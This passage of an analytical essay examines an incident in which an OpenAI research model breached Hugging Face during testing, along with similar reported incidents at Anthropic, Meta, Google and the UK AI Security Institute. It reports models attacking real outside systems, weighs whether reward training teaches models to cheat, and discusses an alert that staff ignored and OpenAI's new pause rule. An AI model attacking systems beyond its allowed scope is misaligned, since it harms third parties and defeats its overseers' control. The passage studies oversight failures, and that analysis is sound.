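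A better-run test would probably also have prevented the incident. OpenAI could have stopped the tests in June, or kept them off after 5 July until it knew what the agents had been doing. Better monitoring might have helped less than OpenAI's estimate suggests, because an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. The June alert was correct and staff traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The *Challenger* engineers faced the opposite burden of proof, because they were expected to show that launching was unsafe.

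Either a better test or a more obedient model would probably have prevented the breach, so asking what would have stopped it does not settle which framework explains it better. If OpenAI had run a better test but left the research model unchanged, the model would still have been willing to attack, and the danger would have returned wherever someone supervised it less closely. That matters for products built on similar models, since users often let agents decide how to do a task. Making the model more obedient, without other changes, would have left OpenAI's managers just as slow to act on the next warning.

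### Similar incidents at other companies

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Sabin (2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). Yang's summary of the New York Times report also names Google.

These disclosures make it hard to blame the breach only on OpenAI's managers. By the one-agent test, the risk across the industry is at least partly structural, because more careful managers at OpenAI would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but other companies' models would still have attacked other targets.

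The disclosures don't show which shared condition is responsible. Supporters of the organizational framework can point out that the companies compete with one another, so all of them have reasons to test quickly. Supporters of the alignment view can point out that the companies train their models in broadly similar ways, by rewarding success at tasks, and may all be teaching them to cheat.

In the UK incident, a commercial deadline is unlikely to explain why the model attacked a stranger's project, because the AI Security Institute, which ran the test, has no model to release. This is limited evidence that such incidents can happen without pressure from rivals when a capable model has few safeguards and a way to reach the internet, though that pressure may make them more likely. The institute chose those conditions, so the way people run tests matters even where nobody is competing.

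According to Yang's summary, OpenAI has had over a dozen of these incidents, more than its rivals. That could mean its precautions are worse, or that it runs more tests or has attracted closer scrutiny. A company with 12 incidents in 1,000 tests would have a better record than one with 3 in 100, but none of the published accounts gives the number of tests. Regulators may not get that number soon either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the research model that carried out most of the breach.
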